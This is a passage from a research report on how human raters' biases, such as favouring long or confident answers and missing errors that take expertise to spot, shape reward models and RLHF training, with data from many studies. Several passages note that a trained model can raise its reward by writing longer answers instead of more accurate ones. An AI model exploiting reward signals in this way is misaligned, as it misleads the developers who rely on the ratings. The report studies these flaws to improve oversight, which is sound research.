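where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward. On accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and correct short answers at 963, which is almost a coin toss. The table converts this and other rating gaps into expected scores for the first answer named.

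| Question and answers compared | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate: short and correct, against short with several major errors | 51% | 81% |
| Better overall: short and correct, against long with several major errors | 42% | 69% |
| More accurate: long and correct, against short and correct | 63% | 69% |

The major errors were easy to spot. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers presumably know this is bad advice, so they probably missed such errors because they were not reading carefully. The website let them submit after 20 seconds, but reading two long answers at 250 words a minute takes 48 seconds. The experts took about two minutes per pair. They were not specialists in the subjects either, and Wu and Aji had left out coding and mathematics questions because those take more effort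 to evaluate.

### Experts also favoured longer answers

The last row of the table shows a cue effect for length. Both answers were correct, and raters were asked only about accuracy and could mark the two as exactly equal. Both groups still leaned towards the longer answer, experts slightly more than crowdworkers.

The overall ratings show the same pattern. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, the long form scored 92 points higher than the short form with the crowd and 154 points higher with the experts. The experts' gap was larger for five of the six kinds. But Wu and Aji describe the experts as the least biased towards length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. The experts' ratings are also imprecise, since some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

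Crowdworkers' smaller rating gap for length does not necessarily mean they cared less about it, because random choices shrink every rating gap, including the one for errors. Several major errors lowered an answer's rating by an average of about 50 points among crowdworkers and 234 among experts. Relative to how much they penalised errors, crowdworkers therefore gave length nearly three times as much weight as experts did. Wanting fuller advice could explain some of the experts' overall preference for longer answers, but not why they rated those answers as more accurate.

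A reward model trained on the experts' choices would learn to subtract about 1.3 points for several major errors and add about 0.9 for writing 100 words instead of 50. With the crowd's choices, the figures would be about 0.3 and 0.5. The experts' labels are clearly better for training a model that still makes major errors, because experts favour a short correct answer over a long wrong one. But once the model stops making those errors, it can still increase its reward by writing longer answers.

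### Confident answers

In the follow-up experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied tone instead of length. They added hidden instructions telling the model to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers on Prolific judged the answers, and the researchers checked 300 of them. The table shows the share of answers in which each group reported a factual error, excluding the model's refusals.

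| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported 57% as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in authoritative ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' labels would conclude that telling the model to sound authoritative had made it more accurate.

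The instructions changed more than the tone, though. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the errors in authoritative answers may have been different and harder to find. Putting the same false claim in both tones would isolate the effect of tone. The sample was also small. The researchers spread the 300 answers over five styles, so 24.6% is probably only about 14 answers.

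The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paying them £0.60 per pair did not encourage much checking. The median worker made more than £13 an hour, and so spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, workers looked for seven kinds of error in each of two answers, which left about 12 seconds per judgment. The researchers labelled answers from their own experiment and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The researchers may have caught more errors than the crowdworkers because they knew more, took longer or expected to find them.

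### Errors that take knowledge to spot

Raters who don't know a subject can miss some errors even when they read carefully. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 specialists in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare answers to questions from Reddit. One specialist criticised an answer about blood clots for the false claim that blood thinners break clots down, which someone without medical knowledge could read several times without noticing the error.

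Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the specialists' explanations for their choices with 50 from the crowdworkers who had labelled WebGPT's answers. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Specialists cited completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times, while crowdworkers cared more about conciseness and specific details. Both groups valued answers that were easy to follow.

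The two groups judged different questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. The crowdworkers could also consult a set of source documents, and they tended to check whether these supported a claim. The raters' explanations show what they thought mattered but don't measure how often they were right.

Specialists in the same field did not always agree. Kappa was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. The other three fields had only one specialist each. Two specialists chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for WebGPT's raters. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to how much each specialist valued qualities such as completeness, not to careless work. Specialists therefore still need instructions that define "better".

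These specialists also tended to choose the longer answer, doing so in 68% of pairs, compared with 52% to 57% for the WebGPT crowdworkers. This is weaker evidence of a cue effect than Wu and Aji's, because the comparison did not control for correctness. In history, for example, specialists preferred the human-written answer to the model's about three-quarters of the time. The human answers averaged 356 words, much longer than the model's, and may also have been more complete.

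Education in another field is a poor substitute for knowing the topic. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, compared answers on subjects such as history, politics and biology. They could use Wikipedia and took about two minutes per pair, but said in interviews that they often could not judge whether an answer was correct because they did not know the topic. They had less trouble noticing when an answer drifted off the subject. In one comparison, they preferred the human-written answer 68% of the time and the model's 14%. The raters Google told to judge Gemini's answers outside their expertise were in a similar position.

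### The same translations on the same scale

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) came closer to changing only the raters. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations of news articles on the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For translations from English into German, the two groups gave the best human version similar scores, 5.31 from the crowd and 5.16 from the professionals. But the professionals gave the best machine version 3.95, more than a point below the crowd's 5.11.

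The crowd also ranked the translations differently. It placed one of the three human translations into German below two machine systems, while the professionals placed all three above every machine system. For translations from Chinese into English, the crowd gave its highest score to a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh out of ten. If the crowd had only been more generous with its scores, the order would have been the same.

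A separate group of professionals marked individual errors and gave more points to serious ones. The best machine translation into German had 0.93 more points per segment for accuracy errors than the best human translation, but only 0.33 more for fluency errors. Its extra errors were therefore mainly in meaning, and a rater who judges by how well the German reads, without carefully comparing it with the original, would miss most of them.

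*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project involving 11 languages, in which crowdworkers also gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

### A few minutes of training

Training crowdworkers costs less than hiring specialists, and *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a short lesson helps people tell human writing from a language model's. Untrained workers on Mechanical Turk were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with the more capable GPT-3. In explaining their GPT-3 answers, they commented on form, such as grammar and style, nearly twice as often as on content. They also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, citing spelling mistakes as signs of both a human and a machine.

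Clark and colleagues then tried three lessons with new participants. In the first, they told participants that repetition and factual errors could help identify machine-written text, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. In the second, they gave participants three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. In the third, they gave the same feedback on three pairs of texts, each with one written by a human and one by a machine. Only the practice texts significantly improved accuracy, to about 55%, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news articles or recipes taken separately.

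Seeing examples did make people pay more attention to content, but the lessons had less effect on how often they were right. The task was unusual because a short recipe by GPT-3 may contain nothing that shows a machine wrote it, and then no amount of knowledge would help. A trained rater could find a false claim in an answer, but telling raters to concentrate on content does not teach them to recognise errors in it.

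### What else differed between the groups

The experts in these comparisons usually had other advantages besides knowledge.

| Comparison | Less expert raters | More expert raters | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, story summaries | Mechanical Turk workers | Freelance writers and editors | Freelancers had interviews and a chance of further work |
| Wu and Aji, chatbot answers | Mechanical Turk workers | People with master's degrees | Experts cost more and judged a smaller sample |
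| Hosking and colleagues, factual errors | Prolific workers | The researchers | Researchers knew the purpose and had no fee per pair |
| Xu and colleagues, long answers | WebGPT's raters | Specialists in the field | Different questions; specialists took 15 to 30 minutes each |
| Freitag and colleagues, German translations | 276 crowdworkers | Six professional translators | About 50 ratings per crowdworker, about 7,000 per professional |

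Some specialists worked slowly without high pay, so better pay does not explain every result. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per question, and specialists took 15 to 30 minutes on each, earning between $6.50 and $13 an hour. The median in the 2025 union survey of data workers was $15. The specialists perhaps took their time because they were asked for a paragraph of explanation or because they took pride in their subject.

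Two translation studies separate knowledge from general ability more carefully. *Attaining the Unattainable?* compares professional translators with bilingual people who have no formal translation qualification. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) compares translators with non-translators who speak the original language at an advanced level. Because both groups in each study can understand the original, a difference in their judgments is more likely to come from professional training, though it could also come from professionals being more careful.

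A stronger design would have each specialist judge answers both inside and outside their own field. Suppose biologists and lawyers judge the same biology and law answers, with the same pay, instructions and time. The accuracies below are invented.

| Raters | Biology answers | Law answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 85% | 65% |
| Lawyers | 60% | 80% |

Biologists lead lawyers by 25 points on biology, and lawyers lead biologists by 15 on law. The average lead of 20 points estimates the effect of knowing the subject, because general carefulness or reading skill raises a rater's scores on both subjects and so cancels out. If crowdworkers scored 55% on both subjects, they would trail the specialists in each field by 30 and 25 points, an average of 27.5. About 8 points of that average would come from something other than knowledge of the subject.

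The same experiment could measure how much length influences each group's judgments if the wrong answer were longer in half of the pairs. Biologists might rely less on length when judging biology than when judging law. If they relied on it equally in both, their knowledge would have made them more accurate without reducing the influence of length. Repeating the experiment with a longer time limit would show whether outsiders can match experts by looking things up.

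Researchers can also choose at random which raters receive some relevant knowledge, which Wood and colleagues did not do in their 1985 experiment on long and short arguments. Before raters judge the two answers about 221, researchers could show half of them a note explaining that a number is prime only if no prime up to its square root divides it. The other half would see an equally long note about the history of prime numbers. Neither note should mention 13, because that would tell raters where the error is. If the first group did better, the cause could not be pay, time or the kind of person who becomes a specialist.

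### Harder errors from newer models

The newest models in these comparisons date from 2023, so the results don't show how large the gap between experts and crowdworkers is for current models. Crowdworkers may find better models harder to judge, as they did when GPT-3 replaced GPT-2 in Clark and colleagues' experiment. But professional translators still found clear faults in the leading translation systems of 2020, even though crowdworkers gave those systems scores close to those of human translations.

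As models improve, the gap between specialists and crowdworkers in catching errors could widen or narrow, depending on which errors remain. Crowdworkers can catch a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day if they read it. If a model stops making such obvious mistakes but still gives wrong advice about blood thinners, specialists will keep finding errors while most crowdworkers find few. If the remaining errors are buried in long calculations, a specialist with three minutes per pair might do little better than a crowdworker.

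## How instructions and presentation change what raters reward

Rewriting the instructions costs a developer much less than hiring specialists and can change which answers raters prefer. The effect is hard to interpret, though, because new instructions often both specify what matters and add to raters' work.

### Looking for errors before giving a score

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues had two groups of Prolific workers judge the same answers. One group, the free scorers, rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other, the error checkers, marked which errors from a list each answer contained and also gave an overall score. The free scorers penalised refusals most and factual errors much less. For almost every kind of error, the error checkers' overall scores followed the marked errors more closely than the free scorers' did.

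Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that looking for particular errors made raters give those errors more weight. But the checkers also earned twice as much per pair, and only their instructions included fact-checking. Judging by the pay figures, a typical free scorer spent less than 83 seconds on a pair, while a typical checker could have spent up to twice that. The list may have changed what raters considered a good answer, or it may have made them read more carefully.

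The result also has a statistical explanation. Suppose half of all raters notice a false date and take a point off the overall score. The marked errors and the deductions match perfectly if the same people do both tasks, but only partly if different people do them. The checkers' scores would therefore follow the marked errors more closely even if the list had changed nobody's judgment. A better test would have everyone do both tasks, with half giving the overall score before seeing the list.

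The list barely changed average scores. The largest drops were 0.13 points for one model and 0.12 for the human-written reference answers, where checkers had marked the most factual errors. The reference answers fell from third to last among the five sources, but the scores were so close that chance could explain the change.

The same experiment shows that instructions don't always work. The researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters were told not to count correct but irrelevant information as a factual error, yet they still marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the ordinary ones. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a bad first impression of an answer leads raters to see other faults in it. The instruction may still have weakened the effect, but every rater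 received it, so there was no uninstructed group for comparison.

### Warning raters about length

Developers could tell raters not to be misled by length. Kapur and colleagues did this in their study of image descriptions, warning participants that a long description might contain less information than a shorter one and asking them to take that into account. They added the warning because earlier research had found that raters rely on length to save effort.

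All 30 participants saw the warning, so the study cannot show what effect it had. The warning may even have influenced the main finding, that people preferred the more detailed of two descriptions of similar length. Length could not have decided those choices, but participants had also read in the warning that information mattered. Without it, some might have chosen the description that read more smoothly.

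To measure the effect of a warning, a researcher would have to give it to a random half of the raters and include both pairs in which the longer answer is right and pairs in which it is wrong. The invented groups from the first section show why both kinds of pair are necessary. A warning might make Group 1's raters less impressed by length without helping them find errors, so that they judged like Group 3. The cue effect would then fall from 40 points to zero, but accuracy would stay at 60%.

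If the researcher tested only pairs in which the longer answer was wrong, the same warning would seem to raise Group 1's accuracy from 40% to 60%. A stronger warning could make raters distrust long answers. Raters who always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score on that test, even though they would be wrong whenever the longer answer was right.

"Check the facts before you choose" is a different instruction because it asks raters to do something that could reveal the error. It might raise accuracy without changing the cue effect, as in Group 2, if raters catch more errors but still go by length when they find none. Raters with a one-minute deadline can follow a warning about length, but they may not have time to check the facts.

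### Does naming a criterion make it count?

Instructions to raters usually name broad qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Even when Wu and Aji asked raters only which of two correct answers was more accurate, the raters leaned towards the longer one.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how the qualities people say they value relate to the answers they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important various qualities were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Up to four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt.

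Participants said they valued helpfulness and factuality most, rating them at about 90 out of 100. The researchers did not ask how much they valued length, but it had the strongest link to their ratings of answers of any feature measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen. Lists and headings added 1.9 points.

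Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. The researchers first used simple text features, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give more weight to the matching feature. The researchers then measured each model's reputation for a quality, using other participants' ratings of its answers on that quality. On this measure, people did favour models that others rated highly on the qualities they themselves prioritised. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

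Raters' stated priorities have some relation to their ratings, but neither measure shows whether an answer was correct, because capitalised words are a poor measure of truth and a model can have an undeserved reputation for accuracy. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who puts facts first could still reward length. Reminding that person that accuracy matters would not correct the mistake.

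More specific statements predicted the effect of length better. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The estimates imply that longer answers would lose roughly all of their usual advantage with someone who had asked for shorter answers in all of those conversations. The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Requests in the same conversation did not predict the weight on length, perhaps because a complaint about one answer is weak evidence of a person's general taste.

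These people were describing their own preferences, not following an employer's instructions, so the results do not show what would happen if a developer assigned the criteria. They do suggest that instructions should name things raters can see or do. For example, "Prefer the more accurate answer" leaves raters to rely on their impression of accuracy, while "Look up every date before choosing" gives them a way to correct that impression if they have the time.

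### Making raters explain their choice

Some projects require raters to give a written reason for each choice. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which compared people's preferences with those of reward models. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting, technical jargon or flattery. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, choosing between an exaggerated version and a plainer one or calling it a tie.

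In the studies of those four features, participants received $1 for a task of three to four minutes. The researchers instructed them to explain their choice in detail and warned that careless submissions would not be accepted. A rater who has to write something specific about two answers has more reason to read them. But rejection depends on the quality of the explanation, and raters can explain a bad choice well. Someone who chooses the long proof that 221 is prime could truthfully write that it names a sound method, sets out each step and is easy to follow.

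Everyone in these four studies had to give a reason for their choice, so Bharadwaj and colleagues cannot show whether giving a reason changed anyone's choice. They compare the choices with human labels in an existing training dataset. The relation between length and preference was about the same in both, but participants in the new studies favoured lists more strongly, and jargon less strongly, than the earlier raters had.

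This is weak evidence about justifications, because the two sets of raters judged different answers. The researchers suggest that lists stood out more in the new pairs because the two answers differed little otherwise. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers. A rater could take that to mean good formatting should count in an answer's favour.

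Raters may also not know why they chose an answer. In PRISM, participants rated how much various qualities had influenced their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these reasons matched participants' impressions of the chosen answer more closely than they matched measurable features of the text. A rater who chose an answer because it was long may sincerely report choosing it because it was informative. The developer would then have a plausible reason and no sign that length had influenced the choice.

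A project could instead ask for a reason that someone else can check, such as one claim from each answer and the source the rater used to verify it. For the pair about 221, the reason could be "13 × 17 = 221", which a reviewer can confirm in seconds. Raters could still choose a claim that is easy to verify, but they could no longer meet the requirement by praising the style.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

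Projects can ask raters to score each answer separately or to choose between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Each person rated 80 answers from 1 to 5 and compared the same answers in 40 pairs, at a different time and in a different order. Two people judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

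Raters agreed with each other about equally often in both formats. Two raters agreed on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred preferences from separate scores, counting equal scores as a tie. The study therefore gives little support to the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable data.

When the same person both scored and compared a pair of answers, the two verdicts matched only 60% of the time. In about 12% of cases, they favoured one answer when scoring and the other when comparing. In the remaining 28%, they preferred one answer in one format and rated the two equal in the other. Some of those ties come from the five-point scale, because a rater who thinks one answer is slightly better may still give both a 4.

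Raters also disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats. They strongly disagreed on about 10% of items when scoring and 13% when comparing, but the two sets overlapped by only 25%. Unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 11%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are inherently ambiguous and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task.

That conclusion may be too strong, because nobody did the same task twice. People change their minds even when the format stays the same, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with repeated and reworded prompts. With only two raters per pair, a few careless or inconsistent judgments could produce a different list of disputes each time. To separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency, the researchers would have needed some people to repeat the scoring task and others to repeat the comparisons.

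The format could still affect whether raters notice an error. A rater who sees only the long proof about 221 may have no reason to doubt it. If the rater also sees an answer that gives 13 times 17, one of the two must be wrong, and a single multiplication shows which. But seeing both answers also makes the difference in length obvious, which could mislead a rater who doesn't do the multiplication. The 720 pairs had no established right answers, so the study cannot show which effect is larger.

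### Reading and listening

People can usually see which of two written answers is longer before reading them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether length matters less when people hear the answers. They chose 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and made spoken versions with a text-to-speech program. They randomly assigned participants to text or audio, and the 94 who remained after attention checks each judged up to 20 pairs. Both groups received the two answers one after the other and rated each from 1 to 100.

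Longer answers scored higher in both groups, but the effect was smaller for listeners. One standard deviation of extra length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). The two groups' average ratings favoured the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what would be expected by chance.

Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length is a less convenient shortcut in audio because listeners cannot skim an answer or see its size. A reader can notice that an answer is long, read the first half and assume that the rest is equally good. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before rating it, which may have made them rely less on length. They spent an average of 136 seconds on a pair, compared with 79 for readers.

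Another possibility is that long answers are less pleasant to hear. A listener who marks one down for taking too long has a reasonable preference about spoken answers, but has not necessarily judged the content more carefully. Listeners and readers may also have been looking for different things. In their comments, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail".

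A follow-up with 30 of the prompts and three other voices complicates the result. The table shows the effect of length in every version and how fast each voice spoke.

| Presentation | Words per minute | Points added by one standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reader's own pace | 5.3 |
| Chatterbox voice | 200 | 6.7 |
| Original voice | 158 | 4.7 |
| Male voice from the same program | 144 | 1.8 |
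| Qwen voice | 131 | 3.0 |

Length mattered more with the fastest voice than in text, so audio does not always weaken the effect of length. Length mattered least with the two slowest voices, which fits the idea that listeners resent the time a long answer takes. But the voices also differed in pitch, expressiveness and sound quality, and only 15 to 17 people heard each of the new ones. To test the skimming explanation directly, researchers could show written answers a few words at a time, at the speed of speech. If readers then relied on length as little as listeners did, the cause would be the fixed pace rather than the sound.

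These results don't establish that listeners were more accurate, because the researchers did not determine which answers were correct. Audio may make some errors harder to catch. A reader of the long proof about 221 can glance back at the stated limit and see that 13 is missing, while a listener has to remember the limit or replay the recording. Listeners returned to the first answer after hearing the second in only 23% of trials.

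## Fine-grained annotation schemes and the models trained on them

When raters give only an overall judgment, either by scoring a single answer or by choosing between two, they don't record whether accuracy or polish decided it. If the accurate answers in the training data also tend to be the polished ones, a reward model can easily learn the wrong reason for those judgments. In fine-grained schemes, raters also record details such as which rule an answer broke or which sentence is false.

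### One answer, four kinds of label

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale and how to store it. Answer A has two short paragraphs:

Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises, which happens even in a sealed bag. Keeping the loaf in the fridge slows this down, and freezing it almost stops it.

The third sentence is false, because starch recrystallises faster in a fridge than at room temperature. Answer B is "Keep it at room temperature, or freeze it." The table shows four ways to label Answer A.

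| Scheme | Label | What the developer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer choice | A is slightly better than B | Whether the rater noticed the false sentence |
| Attribute ratings | Correctness 3 out of 5, clarity 5 out of 5 | Which sentence lowered the correctness rating |
| Span labels | Third sentence: factual error | What the sentence should have been |
| Corrected text | "Keeping the loaf in the fridge speeds this up." | Whether A is better than B |

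A rater who also believes that fridges keep bread fresh would give A full marks for correctness, mark no error and correct nothing. Detailed labels could therefore help raters catch more errors or help the model learn more from the errors they catch. Most of the projects below measured the trained model, so their results combine the two effects.

### Rating separate qualities and giving reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added choices between whole answers to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings. Raters first scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then recorded which answer was better and by how much, and explained why in their own words.

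A rater's written justification can show that a surface cue decided the choice. In one example from the guidelines, two answers about photosynthesis are both correct, and the sample justification gives style, formatting and additional facts as the reasons for choosing the longer one. This choice follows the guidelines, under which correctness ranks above formatting and raters choose the shorter answer only when everything else is equal. Without the justification, though, a developer could mistake the choice for a judgment about accuracy.

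Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100, and one trained on all five ratings scored 92.4. The best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7, and training on helpfulness first and preferences second raised this to 93.7. Adding the other four ratings to helpfulness therefore did not improve the score, but RewardBench tests only which answer a model prefers overall, not whether it can identify the quality the worse answer lacks.

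The written reasons did not help overall either. The researchers trained another kind of model to read both answers and name the better one. It scored 90.0 when it learned only from the raters' choices and 88.1 when it also learned to write out their reasons. Learning the reasons raised its score on difficult chat questions from 80.0 to 82.2 but lowered its score on mathematics and code from 90.9 to 84.9. The training data covered general topics, so the reasons may have taught the model little about checking a program. Wang and colleagues add that more structured reasons or a larger dataset could give a different result.

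They then used their best reward model to train Meta's Llama 3.1 70B language model. Its average answer on one test grew 27%, from 1,729 characters to 2,200, even though raters had been asked to penalise unnecessary text. Its score on a benchmark that adjusts for length also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra text was useful. GPT-4 Turbo judged that benchmark, so the result does not show how much length influenced the human raters.

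### Judging one rule at a time

Rules can capture requirements that raters neglect when they choose the reply they like best. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have a body. A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies.

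One reward model learned from the choices, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Training Sparrow on the choices alone made people prefer its replies much more often, but it also broke more rules. Adding the rule model reduced the violations. The final version broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. It did better on most rules than a version that had only been prompted to behave well, but it did not improve on five, including those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that raters who had never worked with the rules may have chosen replies that broke them.

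They also tested how much labels that name the broken rule improve a classifier. They trained two classifiers on the same ratings of the same conversations, but gave one only a single label for whether the chatbot had broken any rule. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that classifier scored 0.77 at detecting violations, while the one trained on rule-specific labels scored 0.85, or 0.81 with half the training data. Because the ratings were the same, better judgment by the raters cannot explain the gap. However, the second classifier was also given the text of each rule, which may account for part of its advantage.

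A list of rules can miss harms its writers didn't think of. When raters tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed one that none of the specific rules covered. The closest rule to factual accuracy required only that statements be plausible, which the false sentence about the fridge is, so the researchers relied on quoted web evidence to help raters judge facts. They did not measure how much raters favoured longer replies, but they subtracted a small penalty for every token during training.

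### Marking the errors in an answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark errors within answers to factual questions. Each question came with passages containing the relevant facts, so workers needed no outside knowledge. They marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support; and missing information.

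Workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained it. The researchers therefore trained three reward models. One judges the relevance of each clause, the second judges the accuracy of each sentence, and the third judges the completeness of the whole answer. While the language model writes, its reward for token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

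R_k(x, y, j) is reward model k's score for segment j of answer y to prompt x, and w_k is that model's weight. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when token t is the last token of the segment and 0 otherwise, so each score arrives as soon as its segment is complete. The final term is the usual penalty on drift, which compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability under the starting version.

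The relevance and accuracy models give a segment +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. Relevance and completeness are each weighted 0.3, and accuracy is weighted 0.5. For the answer about bread, the language model would lose 0.5 at the end of the third sentence. An ordinary reward model would give one score at the end of the whole answer, without indicating which sentence had lowered it.

The same workers also compared sets of four answers and recorded which they preferred. Both tasks took them about six minutes per question. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small language model by current standards, on each kind of label and had people judge both versions' answers to 200 new questions. The version trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the version trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. When people judged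 overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5% (61 against 49), a difference that chance could explain.

The improvement may not come from better judgment by raters. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used an existing program to score how toxic a text was. They trained one model on the score for the whole text and another on the change in the score after each sentence. The first model's average toxicity score was 0.130 and the second's was 0.081. The same program scored both, so a reward given closer to the error can improve training even when the judge is no more accurate.

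Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) applied span labels to longer answers that required specialist knowledge. For their dataset HaluQuestQA, experts in seven fields marked errors in answers to 698 Reddit questions and explained each one. Each question had one answer from a Reddit user and one from GPT-4. The error categories were factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, unhelpful references and false assumptions in the question itself.

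The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to find sentences with missing information and explain what was missing. It picked out the same sentences as the experts 37% of the time, up from 24% before training. The experts' explanations often cited web pages. The model learned to imitate these citations but not to look up sources, and it made up links in about 20% of test cases. Generating 20 explanations and keeping the most consistent one halved that rate.

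A second model then rewrote answers using this feedback. On one set of general questions, an automatic checker found errors in 22.9% of the original answers and 3.8% of the rewritten ones. Asking the second model only for a more complete and accurate answer reduced the figure to 6.1%, so the sentence-level feedback accounts for only about 2 points of the 19-point drop. Across three datasets, people preferred the rewritten answers to the originals about 84% of the time, but they did not compare the rewritten answers with those from the simpler request. Feedback about missing information tends to make answers longer, so a preference for length could explain part of that 84%.

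### Correcting the text

Corrections can keep many surface cues out of the labels. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct a model's image descriptions by changing only the false parts, and each original formed a preference pair with its corrected version. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each.

For the bread answer, the preferred version would have "speeds this up" and the rejected one "slows this down". The two versions have almost the same length, layout and tone, so training on the pair does little to make the model favour any of those features. Raters never choose between a polished answer and a plain one, so they don't have to resist surface cues. An error they miss also does less harm, because it appears in both versions and the label neither rewards nor penalises it. When raters choose between whole answers,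 their choice can reward a false sentence that makes an answer look more complete.

Yu and colleagues trained the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, and gave the corrected words five times the weight of the rest. Human checkers then looked for false statements in its answers to 146 prompts. Before training, 74.7% of answers contained at least one, and afterwards 55.5% did. Fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images accounted for half of that improvement, lowering the figure to 65.1% on its own. But it did not reduce false claims about which objects were in the picture, which appeared in 33.6% of answers at the start, 34.3% after the fine-tuning and 21.9% after training on the corrections.

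About 200 corrected answers reduced errors as much as roughly ten times as many overall preference labels from another project. The two sets covered different answers, so label format may not explain the whole difference.

A model can reduce the share of its answers that contain an error by writing less. A second test helps rule this out as the only explanation, because it measures the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, which fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. Mentioning fewer objects would not lower that share if the model were wrong about them equally often, though mentioning only the most obvious objects could.

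### Combining the parts into one reward

Training needs a single number, so a developer who collects separate judgments of an answer has to decide how much each one counts. Those weights amount to an overall judgment of quality. They are easier to inspect than a rater's choice between two answers, but they can bring back the preference for length that the separate judgments were meant to remove.

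The answer about bread shows how this happens. The table applies Wu and colleagues' weights for relevance and accuracy but leaves out completeness, the penalty on drift and any discounting of later rewards. Each sentence is a single relevant clause, so a true sentence adds 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and a false one adds 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

| Answer | True sentences | False sentences | Total | Total divided by number of sentences |
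|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Corrected | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| Original plus two true sentences | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| One true sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

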